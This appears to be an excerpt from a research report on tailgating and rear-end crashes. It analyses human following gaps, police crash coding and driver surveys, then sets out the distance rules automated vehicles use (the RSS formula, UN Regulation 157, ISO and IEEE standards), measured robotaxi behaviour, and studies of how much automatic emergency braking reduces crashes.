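Estimating how much risk a short gap adds requires knowing how often drivers follow closely without crashing. Finding close following in a quarter of crashes would suggest a large added risk if drivers follow closely 5 percent of the time, but almost none if they do so 25 percent of the time.

The 100-Car study gives a partial answer. Lee and colleagues measured the time gap at the moment the leader's brake lights came on, in events where the leader was slowing and the participant avoided it:

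| Time gap when the leader began to brake | 110 near-crashes | 2,097 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest tenth: less than | 0.58 s | 0.67 s |
| Shortest quarter: less than | 0.81 s | 0.98 s |
| Median | 1.38 s | 1.53 s |
| Longest quarter: more than | 2.46 s | 2.69 s |
| Longest tenth: more than | 3.35 s | 4.37 s |

By interpolation between these figures, about a third of the drivers in near-crashes and a quarter of those in incidents were less than one second behind the vehicle ahead. In both groups, roughly three in five were less than two seconds behind. More than 500 incidents therefore began at a gap of less than a second and ended without contact.

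These figures still do not represent ordinary driving. The table includes only events in which something unusual happened, and drivers who follow closely will have more of them. Everyday gaps are therefore probably longer, by an unknown amount. The drivers also came from one congested metropolitan area. A sensor that timed every vehicle passing a fixed point would give a better baseline, provided it left out cars that were not following another vehicle.

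Many of the time gaps in the table leave an ordinary driver little or no time to react. Lee and colleagues nevertheless concluded from the same data that the vast majority of these drivers were not necessarily following too closely, because time to collision was two seconds or more in about 90 percent of cases when the leader began to brake. Time gaps are the better measure because time to collision does not detect steady tailgating, as the previous section explained.

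Their stronger argument is that the leaders in these events mostly braked moderately, with only 15 percent exceeding 0.55 g (about 5.4 m/s²), and the followers could usually brake harder. The median follower in near-crashes reached 0.74 g.

Very hard braking is rare. Lee and colleagues also extracted about 189,000 braking events, nearly all from uneventful driving, and 95 percent of them peaked below 0.37 g. Only one in 2,000 exceeded 0.7 g, about the braking rate in the previous section's worked example of a tailgater hitting the car ahead. Each uneventful trip therefore makes following closely seem safer than it is.

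### What "following too closely" means in a police record

Unlike video, police records cover millions of crashes but contain no measurement of the gap between the vehicles. An officer arrives after the impact, when the vehicles have stopped and may have been moved, and has to infer the gap from damage, skid marks and what the drivers say. Those accounts may also leave out distraction, since a driver who was reading a message has good reason not to mention it.

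Hitting the car ahead also seems to prove that the driver was following too closely. Knipling and colleagues warned that "following too closely" on a police report may be a default traffic violation rather than the main cause of the crash. Their specialists identified close following in 24.3 percent of the weighted crashes into stationary vehicles, even though few such crashes should involve a close follower reacting too late to sudden braking. They looked for cases in which the leader had stopped less than a second before impact, which would have explained the finding, and found none.

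Earlier estimates understated the role of inattention. According to Virginia Tech, they put it at around 25 percent of all crashes, while the 100-Car study, which filmed drivers, found it in the three seconds before nearly 80 percent of crashes. Part of the increase comes from the study's definition of inattention, which included glances at mirrors and out of windows. But a large part must be behaviour that drivers never reported.

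The police code also affects statistics on aggression. In a 2018 summary, Safe Home Alabama lists "following too close" as by far the most common primary cause in the state's aggressive-driving crashes. Such a ranking can include both a distracted driver cited for following too closely and one who was chasing the car ahead with headlights flashing.

### Pressing the driver ahead

Most drivers condemn tailgating. For *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*, Zhang and Steinbach (2026) surveyed 2,699 American drivers in the summer of 2025 on behalf of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. About 90 percent called switching lanes quickly and driving close behind other vehicles very or extremely dangerous, and about 95 percent thought people important to them would disapprove of it.

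Two-thirds of drivers surveyed believed that others drove more aggressively than they did, while one in ten admitted to being more aggressive than others. Drivers who rated themselves as more skilful were more likely to report rapid lane changes or tailgating. The survey grouped those two behaviours together, so its results don't show how many people do only one of them.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Aggressive Driving and Road Rage* (2025) is based on a separate survey of 3,020 drivers, of whom 96 percent reported some aggressive behaviour in the past year and 11 percent reported something violent. The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the most common behaviour was speeding up as a traffic light changed from yellow to red, which 82 percent admitted, according to AAA Northeast's *AAA Study Finds 96% of Drivers Admit to Driving Aggressively*.

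Drivers said they wanted to arrive sooner, teach other drivers how to behave, or punish and retaliate, which explains some deliberate tailgating. The strongest predictor of frequent aggression was how aggressively other people in the area drove. In focus groups, drivers described a tailgater as someone trying to control them from another vehicle. One man had recently pumped his brakes several times to make a tailgater drop back. This did not work, and it is risky because the lead car brakes without warning when the gap is shortest.

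Some drivers tailgate to stop other cars from merging in front of them. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reports that 34 percent of drivers in the Foundation's 2023 index said they had done this in the previous 30 days. If that second-hand figure is right, many people tailgate without being angry at the driver ahead.

These surveys do not measure crashes. NHTSA has cautioned that drivers do not accurately report their crashes or their risky driving because they forget, feel embarrassed or worry about their insurance premiums. The surveys count anyone who did something at least once in a month or a year, so a driver who tailgated once counts the same as one who tailgates daily.

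Cameras do not record motive, so the crash studies cannot show whether a driver was following closely to intimidate the driver ahead or out of habit. A driver trying to intimidate someone is probably watching that person's car, so most such crashes should be among those that the specialists blamed on close following without inattention. Those crashes made up 7.1 percent of the weighted sample. This is a rough upper limit on the share caused by intimidation, since some of them must have involved drivers with no hostile intent.

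### Would longer gaps prevent these crashes?

If, as the SHRP 2 results suggest, drivers who look away almost never crash when they have a gap of more than two seconds, then in principle a longer gap would have prevented most of the crashes that followed a glance away. The National Academies analysis concludes that longer time gaps might have prevented a major portion of the crashes in its sample, and it recommends safe gaps as a key target for programmes that try to change driving behaviour.

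But this is an inference from crash records, and drivers who keep long gaps may also be more careful about when they look away, or drive more often in light traffic, where the car ahead is less likely to stop. Either would make long gaps look more protective than they are. A proper test would lengthen the gaps of some drivers and not others, for instance by painting spacing marks on one stretch of motorway, and compare both gaps and crashes. A trial that measured only gaps would not show whether drivers used the extra room to look away more.

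It is also hard to get people to keep longer gaps. The National Academies analysis describes lasting changes in driver behaviour as notoriously difficult to achieve. Its best examples of success are company programmes that monitor commercial drivers and give them feedback, which have produced long-term improvement, and similar schemes for teenagers. Private motorists have no employer to watch them, though an insurer that tracks driving could reward longer gaps. Drivers in the AAA focus groups also said that when they left extra space, somebody else pulled into it.

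A longer gap helps a human driver largely by leaving time to react after a moment of inattention. An automated vehicle monitors the road continuously, so it avoids much of the inattention problem even at a human following distance. If such a vehicle seldom hits the car ahead, its longer gap may be only part of the reason.

### How much tailgating accounts for

The studies give very different shares for close following:

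| Evidence | Crashes | What counts as close following | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knipling and colleagues | 74 | Primary cause, without inattention | 7.1% |
| Knipling and colleagues | 74 | Any contribution, including alongside inattention | 26.5% |
| 100-Car study (Virginia Tech) | 14 | Gap of two seconds or less at the onset of the event | 14% |
| SHRP 2 (National Academies) | Not given here | Gap of two seconds or less when the last glance began | Almost all crashes after a glance |

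Much of the spread comes from how close following is defined. The last row counts a gap of 1.8 seconds as close, but few people would call that tailgating, and an attentive driver can usually stop within it. The shares also depend on when the gap is measured and how crashes with two causes are counted. When a driver following at 0.9 seconds looks away and hits the car ahead, either a longer gap or a better-timed glance might have prevented the crash, so it counts under both causes. The shares can therefore add up to more than 100 percent.

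None of these shares is adjusted for how often drivers follow closely in ordinary driving. Knipling and colleagues found close following in 26.5 percent of crashes. If drivers follow that closely 10 percent of the time, close following would appear in about 10 percent of crashes even if it added no risk. Its added risk would then explain (26.5 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10), or 18 percent, of crashes. The figure would be 23 percent if drivers follow that closely 5 percent of the time, and 8 percent if they do so 20 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that close followers are otherwise like other drivers, and the result is uncertain because a single crash involving a sneeze counts for 7.9 percent of the sample.

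Tailgating by attentive drivers seems to cause somewhat under a tenth of rear-end crashes, and close following seems to add to the risk in perhaps another tenth, where the driver also looked away. Keeping everyone more than two seconds behind the car ahead could prevent more crashes than that, because the extra room would also protect drivers who looked away without tailgating.

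## How automated vehicles choose their distance and brake

An automated vehicle does not look away from the road, so it could in principle follow more closely than people do and still stop in time. Its following distance depends mostly on how hard its designers assume the car ahead might brake and how hard they let the automated vehicle brake in response.

### From sensor to brake

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) divide automated driving into sensing, planning and acting. An automated vehicle repeats this cycle many times a second. All three researchers worked at Mobileye, which supplies driver assistance systems to carmakers.

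Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) locate the vehicle ahead. Radar also measures its relative speed directly, from the change in frequency of the echo, while a human driver has to judge it from how quickly the vehicle appears to grow. Because any one sensor can miss something, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent systems to detect every object.

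The software then predicts what the vehicle ahead will do over the next few seconds, such as holding its speed, braking or turning off the road. It also tracks cars in the next lane that might pull in. It uses these predictions to plan a path and a speed, and the brakes or motor carry out the plan. Some designs add a separate monitor that checks each plan against a safety rule before the car follows it.

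Some systems have no explicit rule for following distance. According to *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025), recent systems built on large neural networks mostly learn to reproduce recorded human driving. Such a system may learn human following distances unless its designers correct for them.

### The constant time-gap rule

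The simplest explicit rule keeps the same time gap at every speed, plus a few metres so that the cars don't touch when they stop:

target gap = s + hv

Here s is the distance kept at standstill, h is the chosen time gap and v is the car's speed. With s = 3 m and h = 1.5 seconds, a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s, or 31 mph) aims to stay 23.8 m behind the vehicle ahead.

A basic controller turns this target into an acceleration:

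acceleration = k₁ × (actual gap − target gap) + k₂ × (leader's speed − own speed)

The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car corrects each error. Suppose k₁ is 0.2 and k₂ is 0.5, the gap is 20 m instead of 23.8 m, and the leader is 1 m/s slower. The gap error contributes −0.8 m/s² and the speed difference −0.5 m/s², so the car brakes gently at 1.3 m/s².

This controller is comfortable in ordinary traffic but too weak in an emergency. If the car is at its target gap and the leader brakes at 7 m/s², after half a second the leader is 3.5 m/s slower and the gap is only 0.9 m shorter. The formula then gives a deceleration of 1.9 m/s², far less than necessary. Larger constants would help but would make the car jerk at every small change in the traffic. Designers therefore combine a gentle rule for following with a strict one that applies when the gap becomes unsafe.

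### The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance

The best-known strict rule is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derived from the legal idea that drivers owe others reasonable care. RSS has five principles, beginning with "Do not hit someone from behind." For two cars travelling the same way, it sets the minimum distance at

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2c

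This is the safe-distance equation for human drivers, modified to allow for the following car speeding up at the moment the leader brakes. Here v and u are the speeds of the follower and the leader, and ρ is the follower's response time. The follower accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b, while the leader brakes by at most c. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

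Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave regulators to set the values. For illustration, the example below assumes that both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and c = 8 m/s².

| Term | What it measures | Value at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| vρ | Distance covered during the response time at the original speed | 6.9 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra distance if the follower is accelerating | 0.3 m |
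| (v + aρ)²/2b | Follower's braking distance, from its new, higher speed | 18.5 m |
| u²/2c | Leader's braking distance, which is subtracted | 12.1 m |
| d | Minimum distance | 13.6 m |

At this speed, 13.6 m is a time gap of just under one second. An automated car that responds in half a second and brakes as assumed can stop in time at that distance, though many people would call it tailgating. The allowance for acceleration accounts for 2.6 m of the 13.6 m.

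When the gap falls below d, RSS requires a "proper response". For ρ seconds the car may do anything except accelerate at more than a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying this rule never hits the one ahead. Two cars cannot collide without first coming closer than d, and d is exactly the distance the follower needs to avoid a collision if it starts its response at that moment and the leader brakes as hard as the model assumes it can. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the model, also proves the result for cars in the same lane.

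RSS protects a car much less well against being hit from behind than against hitting the car ahead, because it makes the follower responsible for the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered what would happen if the front car also had to speed up when another car approached fast from behind. It might have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the one ahead at the same time. The fifth RSS principle still requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

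### How the assumed braking rates change the distance

Each row of the next table changes one assumption in the example.

| Change to the example | Minimum distance | As a time gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 m | 0.98 s |
| Leader may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 16.0 m | 1.15 s |
| Leader may brake at no more than 6 m/s² | 9.6 m | 0.69 s |
| Leader may stop instantly | 25.7 m | 1.85 s |
| Follower commits to only 4 m/s² | 22.9 m | 1.65 s |
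| Response takes 1.5 s | 34.8 m | 2.51 s |
| Both cars at 30 m/s (67 mph) | 39.1 m | 1.30 s |

If designers assume the leader will never brake harder than 6 m/s², their car can follow at 9.6 m. But many cars can brake harder than that on a dry road, and if the leader does, the proof no longer holds. A car that allows for the leader stopping instantly has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They argue that regulators should set reasonable values for everyone.

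The follower's braking rate has the opposite effect. A car guaranteed to brake at only 4 m/s², perhaps for passenger comfort, needs 9 m more room than one guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s². Response time has the largest effect in the table. A follower that took as long to respond as a surprised human would need two and a half times the distance.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, object that the formula is reliable only if the car has accurate inputs. The car needs to know the state of its own brakes and tyres, something about those of the car ahead, and the slope and grip of the road. Changing conditions can also put a car in danger while everyone obeys the rules. If the leader is on dry tarmac and the follower reaches an icy patch where it can brake at only 1.5 m/s², the minimum distance in the example rises from 13.6 m to 69 m, and the follower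 cannot open that gap instantly.

Koopman and colleagues doubt that people would want to use a car that always assumed the road was icy, though this would solve the problem in theory. They propose a distance equation that covers more of these cases. They also divide a car's operating conditions into small, strictly bounded sets, so that designers can prove safety for each set with its own values. The car must then recognise which set it is in, which leaves some of the difficulty with its sensors.

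In RSS, the follower avoids the leader by braking. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) also counts swerving. This allows closer following at high speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed while the time a car needs to move one width sideways hardly changes. At low speed, cars still keep the RSS distance. A swerve needs free space beside the car, so the benefit is smallest in dense traffic, where close following would be most useful.

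*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the model to cars that send part of their driving computation to outside computers. Any delay in the connection counts towards the response time. In the example at 50 km/h, each extra tenth of a second adds 2 m to the minimum distance.

### Legal and technical minimums

UN Regulation 157, from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system that drives within its lane on suitable roads and asks the human to take over when necessary. For speeds up to 60 km/h it sets a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead:

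| Speed | Cars and vans | Buses and heavier goods vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 km/h | 1.0 s (2.0 m) | 1.2 s (2.4 m) |
| 30 km/h | 1.3 s (10.8 m) | 1.8 s (15.0 m) |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s (20.8 m) | 2.2 s (30.6 m) |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s (26.7 m) | 2.4 s (40.0 m) |

Above 60 km/h, up to a maximum speed of 130 km/h, the car must follow the following-distance rules of the country it is in. At 50 km/h the UN minimum is about 7 m longer than the RSS distance in the worked example. The UN minimum also increases more quickly with speed than the distance for a constant time gap, which makes sense when the two cars may brake at different rates.

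Regulation 157 also requires the car to avoid hitting a leader that brakes as hard as it can, unless that leader has just cut in and shortened the gap. The car must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle from any speed it is allowed to reach, so the manufacturer has to set the top speed according to how far ahead the sensors can detect vehicles. At 130 km/h, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 127 m to stop.

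When a slower vehicle cuts in, the regulation requires the automated car to avoid a collision if the time to collision, measured when the other vehicle crosses into the car's lane, is longer than the speed difference divided by 12 m/s², plus 0.35 seconds. This amounts to braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. At a speed difference of 20 km/h, the car must avoid hitting any vehicle that cuts in more than about 4.5 m ahead. The rule applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

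The car must then restore its minimum distance at the next opportunity, without braking harshly unless there is an emergency. When it changes lanes, it generally must not force a vehicle approaching from behind to decelerate at more than 3 m/s².

Adaptive cruise control has looser limits. The 2018 edition of ISO's standard, *Intelligent transport systems*, allows time gaps as short as 0.8 seconds, below the one-second cut-off for tailgating. Above 8 m/s the system must also offer at least one setting between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds, but the driver doesn't have to use it. The standard does not require the system to react to stationary vehicles. An earlier edition, ISO (2010), limited automatic braking to an average of 3.5 m/s² over two seconds, about half the deceleration of a hard stop. These limits are acceptable only because a human driver is supposed to be watching. ISO has drafted a replacement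 for the 2018 edition.

IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers the assumptions used in an automated vehicle's safety model, not the distance the vehicle must keep. According to an overview of the draft (IEEE, 2022), the standard takes the view that human drivers plan for what experience tells them to expect rather than for the theoretical worst case. The model must therefore assume a maximum braking rate for the vehicle ahead that is "reasonably foreseeable". If there is also a vehicle behind, the model must include assumptions about how late its driver may respond and how weakly it may brake. These assumptions provide a reason for the automated vehicle to avoid stopping abruptly in front of a close follower, which the basic RSS rule for following does not.

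According to the overview, the standard sets no specific pass or fail criteria for a given scenario, so two cars can both comply and keep different distances. In a companion guide, IEEE (2024) describes ways to find and check suitable values. IEEE has since approved an amendment to the standard. The overview identifies only two such assumptions already in regulation. German law lets an automated vehicle assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², which gives a distance of 16.0 m in the RSS example. Regulation 157 treats any deceleration above 5 m/s² by the automated car as an emergency manoeuvre.

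In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they require systems to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Three months earlier, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said they relied less on strict tests than on a safety case and monitoring after launch, according to a session report published by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs. In a safety case, the manufacturer uses evidence to argue that its system is safe, so a manufacturer that chooses a short following distance has to justify it.

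### How much room automated vehicles leave in practice

Of the systems measured, Autoware, an open-source driving system, was the most cautious. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested it behind a vehicle that pulled away, cruised and then stopped. Autoware had no collisions in 120 runs. Its shortest time headway while cruising in each run had a median of 8.5 seconds and was never below 5.5 seconds. The upper limit for normal driving in the assessment was 2.2 seconds. Autoware began to move about two seconds after the vehicle ahead did and always stopped at least 7.4 m behind it.

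At 50 km/h, 8.5 seconds is about 118 m, which a person in ordinary traffic would hardly call following. The result shows how cautious software can be, but it is weak evidence about robotaxis, which have to fit into city traffic and satisfy paying passengers.

Recordings from real streets show a smaller difference. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) compared automated and human-driven cars in city traffic. Both kept similar headways on entry, where signals and queues set the spacing, but the automated cars kept more room on exit, where traffic left them more choice.

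Much of the published research on robotaxi behaviour uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of short recordings from Waymo's cars. Zhang and colleagues tested whether these recordings still represent how robotaxis drive. In January 2023 they filmed driverless robotaxis in Phoenix and Chandler, Arizona, from a helicopter with a high-resolution camera. They compared the cars' movements with those in the dataset when the cars pulled away from traffic lights, followed other cars and changed lanes.

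In all three, the Phoenix driving fell outside the range of behaviour in the public data, which contained too few short headways and abrupt decelerations. The public recordings date from before 2021, and the software has changed since. Waymo also processed them with a method that uses later moments to correct earlier ones, which smooths out sudden movements such as hard braking. Zhang and colleagues caution that differences between cities and between measuring methods may explain part of the gap. Still, studies based only on the public data probably make robotaxis appear to brake more gently and follow at longer distances than they did by 2023.

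### More assertive driving

Robotaxis' reputation for caution comes partly from passengers. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), riders described robotaxis as overly cautious and said that other drivers easily cut the vehicles off. One rider said that drivers in Wuhan would not necessarily yield. Companies have a commercial reason to respond to such complaints, since slow trips cost them money and annoy riders.

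Waymo said in 2025 that it wanted its robotaxis to be "confidently assertive". Tesla moved in the same direction in October 2025, when it added a driving profile called Mad Max to its driver assistance software. Tesla described the profile as faster and quicker to change lanes than the existing Hurry profile. NHTSA then contacted the company for more information.

Neither statement included a time gap. A car can drive faster, take smaller openings at junctions and change lanes more often without following more closely, although moving into a small space will at least briefly leave it with a short gap ahead. Individual incidents are even weaker evidence about following distance. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) describes a November 2026 video from San Francisco of a Waymo trying to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. The car failed to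 recognize what the police were doing or failed to obey them, which could happen with any following distance.

Automated vehicles do not all keep long following distances, and their software changes so quickly that old measurements do not apply to current fleets. A crash rate from 2020 and a time gap from 2026 may come from cars that drive quite differently.

### What designers trade off

Longer gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car is 5 m long and travels at 30 m/s, a lane carries about 3,090 cars an hour with a time gap of one second, 1,660 with two seconds, and 415 with Autoware's 8.5 seconds. Real traffic has a mix of gaps, so one car with a long gap has a much smaller effect than these figures suggest.

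A longer gap also gives other drivers room to pull in. At 30 m/s, a two-second gap is 60 m, and a car that enters the middle of it leaves less than one second on either side. The automated car then has to slow down to rebuild its gap, which may lead another driver to pull in.

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used the Waymo dataset to compare 706 cases of drivers cutting in front of the robotaxi with 3,172 cases of drivers cutting in front of human-driven cars. The median distance between the merging car and the one behind it was 7.6 m for the robotaxi and 9.6 m for human-driven cars. At similar speeds the difference was nearly as large, 7.5 m against 9.3 m. The robotaxi also slowed more afterwards, by a median of 2.4 km/h, compared with 1.4 km/h for human-driven cars.

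Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers exploit the robotaxi's caution, while others trust it to brake. A less worrying possibility is that drivers merged at shorter distances because they were pulling away, which makes a shorter distance safe. The cars that merged in front of the robotaxi were faster than it by a median of 6.9 km/h, so the gap was usually growing. Cut-ins under 5 m were also less common in front of the robotaxi (9.1 percent against 14.4 percent).

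The raw counts do not show whether robotaxis attract more cut-ins. Each recording contains one robotaxi and often many human-driven cars, so most cut-ins will involve human drivers whatever the robotaxi does. The recordings are also short clips chosen for their interactions, and the study counted only cars that entered within 25 m of the vehicle behind.

In such a cut-in the robotaxi was probably travelling at around 45 km/h, where Regulation 157 would require about 18 m between the cars. A gap of 7.6 m is less than half of that. The simple controller described earlier would brake at about 1.9 m/s² to restore the distance, even though the merging car was pulling away. Designers can make the controller restore the distance more gradually, but the car then spends longer with a short gap.

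Following closely leaves less room for cut-ins, but it depends on a fast response and good brakes. At 30 m/s, a car that responds in half a second needs a gap of only 15 m if it brakes as hard as the car ahead. If the car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² and the follower at only 7, the follower needs 34 m, or 1.1 seconds. The weaker brakes account for 19 m of that gap, which a faster response would not reduce.

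A short gap also forces harder braking. Suppose the leader brakes from 30 m/s to a stop at 7 m/s² and the automated car responds after half a second. With a gap of 0.8 seconds, the shortest the cruise control standard allows, the automated car has to brake at 6.1 m/s² or more to avoid a collision. With a gap of two seconds, 4.1 m/s² is enough. The car can stop safely in both cases, but the longer gap gives the driver behind more time to react.

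## What automatic braking and adaptive cruise control have done in human-driven cars

Automated vehicles both keep a gap and brake early, so it is hard to tell from their crash records which prevents more collisions. The two effects are easier to separate in ordinary cars, because automatic emergency braking acts when a collision is imminent and leaves the following distance to the driver, while adaptive cruise control holds a time gap and brakes only moderately. Millions of cars have these systems, so the samples are far larger than for robotaxis. One study of driver assistance drew on 2.1 million vehicles in relevant crashes, whereas the federal files on Level 4 vehicles described 977 separate incidents up to the end of 2024.

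### How many rear-end collisions automatic braking prevents

According to NHTSA's *Final Rule Automatic Emergency Braking Systems Light Vehicles*, an automatic emergency braking system detects an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver has not, or brakes harder if the driver is braking too weakly. Most cars that have it also have forward collision warning, which alerts the driver first.

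*Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared crashes per insured vehicle year between cars whose buyers had chosen these systems as options and cars of the same models without them. It used police-reported crashes in 22 states from 2010 to 2014. For low-speed braking, which worked only up to 19 mph, it compared two Volvo models with other makers' luxury cars.

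| System | Hit the car ahead | Hit the car ahead, with injuries | Hit from behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | −27% | −20% | −13% |
| Low-speed braking, no warning | −43% | −45% | −12% |
| Warning plus braking at higher speeds | −50% | −56% | +20% |

From the bottom row, Cicchino estimated that equipping every car would have prevented almost a million police-reported rear-end crashes in 2014.

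The newest large studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. According to NHTSA's *PARTS*, the federal government pays for the work and MITRE, a non-profit, does the analysis. The carmakers have a stake in the results, and the partnership acts only when every member agrees. It publishes pooled figures, so outsiders cannot tell which maker's brakes work best.

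*Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (PARTS, 2025) uses equipment records from nine carmakers for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE matched these records to police reports from 16 states by vehicle identification number. The reports do not record how far each car had travelled, so PARTS used how often other drivers hit a car from behind to approximate how much it was on the road. If the ratio of hitting the vehicle ahead to being hit from behind is half as high for cars with automatic braking as for cars without it, the estimated reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead is 50 percent.

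| Severity of crash | Crashes with automatic braking | Crashes without | Estimated reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 115,223 | 467,498 | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| Moderate injury or worse | 8,375 | 37,663 | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 1,064 | 4,680 | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |

The smaller effect on the worst crashes fits the pattern that the deadliest rear-end collisions begin with a large difference in speed. PARTS also suggests driver impairment as a cause. If a system slows a car from 50 to 25 mph before impact, police still record a crash, but they may no longer record an injury. The injury estimates therefore combine crashes prevented with crashes made milder. Police officers, not doctors, judged the injuries.

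Newer cars did somewhat better. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* puts the reduction at 46 percent for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 percent for 2021 to 2023. So many recent cars have automatic braking that few without it remain for comparison. PARTS therefore corrects its estimates for cars from 2020 onwards, to avoid attributing the effects of other safety improvements to automatic braking.

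Pickup trucks benefited less. In *Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes*, Cicchino (2023) analyzed crashes in 25 states from 2017 to 2020 and found that automatic braking cut a pickup's risk of hitting the vehicle ahead by 34 percent. Forward collision warning alone did not clearly reduce the total number of these crashes, but it reduced those with injuries by 22 percent.

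PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examines when automatic braking helps least. Among 495,253 crashes in which a car hit the one ahead, cars with the system made up a larger share than average when the driver was older, the road curved or the surface was wintry. This is indirect evidence that the system works less well in those conditions, because the study did not measure effectiveness. The pattern is consistent with the 2025 injury study, which found automatic braking less effective for older drivers and on poor road surfaces.

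Physics explains at least why automatic braking is less effective on wintry roads. A car travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) that begins braking two seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle has 30 m left. It needs 16 m to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², but 75 m on ice that allows only 1.5 m/s².

All these studies record whether the car was built with the system, but not whether the driver had switched it off. The estimates therefore describe cars as people use them, and a system that is always on probably has a slightly larger effect.

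Automatic braking achieved this without keeping a longer following distance for the driver. Some drivers may drop back after repeated warnings, but most of the benefit presumably comes from the system braking when the driver fails to. Early braking could therefore account for much of an automated vehicle's advantage over human drivers.

### Do other drivers hit these cars from behind more often?

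Sudden automatic braking may explain the 20 percent increase in Cicchino's 2017 results. A car that brakes hard and unexpectedly gives the driver behind less time to react, and a car that stops just short of the one ahead can still be hit from behind. False alarms could add to the problem by making a car brake unnecessarily.

However, the same study found fewer hits from behind among cars with low-speed braking, which also stop without the driver's input. The warning-plus-braking systems were also optional, and their buyers may have driven in heavier traffic or covered more miles, which insured vehicle years do not measure. If those buyers drove 20 percent more than the comparison group, they would have been hit 20 percent more often even if the brakes had no effect. The 50 percent reduction in hitting the car ahead would then be a 58 percent reduction per mile.

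PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) tests this with mileage for individual vehicles. Each of the nine carmakers supplied mileage readings for one small SUV and one pickup from model years 2018 to 2023, covering 8.6 million vehicles in total. The readings were taken at dealer visits or sent by the vehicles. PARTS estimated each vehicle's mileage at the end of every year and linked it to police reports. The rates and unadjusted differences here are calculated from the paper's counts.

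| | With automatic braking | Without | Unadjusted difference | PARTS's adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 66.8 billion | 23.7 billion | | |
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 6,104 (0.091 per million miles) | 5,213 (0.220) | −58% | −50% |
| Hit from behind | 25,925 (0.388 per million miles) | 10,502 (0.443) | −12% | −6% |

The adjustment accounts for model year, calendar year, state and whether the vehicle belonged to a fleet. The interval for being hit from behind is a 1 to 10 percent reduction. A second version of the analysis, which treats every vehicle separately, gives a wider interval, from a 14 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase. PARTS also cites an earlier study in which pickups with automatic braking were hit from behind less often per registered vehicle year.

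The 2025 study therefore did not replicate the 2017 increase, and even its wider interval excludes anything near 20 percent. The two studies cover different vehicles and generations of the technology, and early systems may have braked more abruptly than later ones. PARTS had no information on drivers' ages or where they drove, and differences in these could hide a small increase.

The rates in the table also suggest that the brakes alone could not have caused a 20 percent rise in being hit from behind. Halving the 0.220 strikes per million miles would prevent about 0.11, while a 20 percent rise in being hit from behind would add about 0.09. About four in every five prevented collisions would have to end with a police-reported hit from behind, unless false alarms caused some of those hits.

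PARTS ran the mileage study mainly to check its own method, which uses how often a car is hit from behind as a stand-in for its time on the road. If automatic braking made other drivers hit a car from behind more often, the method would overestimate its time on the road and so overstate the benefit of the brakes. With a true reduction of 50 percent, the method would show 58 percent if hits from behind rose by 20 percent, and 47 percent if they fell by 6 percent. On the same vehicles, PARTS got 48 percent from this method, close to the 50 percent from mileage.

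The counts are also useful for judging robotaxis. Vehicles without automatic braking were hit from behind twice as often as they rear-ended another vehicle, probably in part because they were newer than most of the traffic around them. For vehicles with automatic braking, the ratio was more than four to one because they hit others less often. A fleet whose rear-end collisions are mostly hits from behind may therefore be doing nothing to provoke them, and only the rate of those hits per mile can show whether it is.

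### What adaptive cruise control can and cannot prevent

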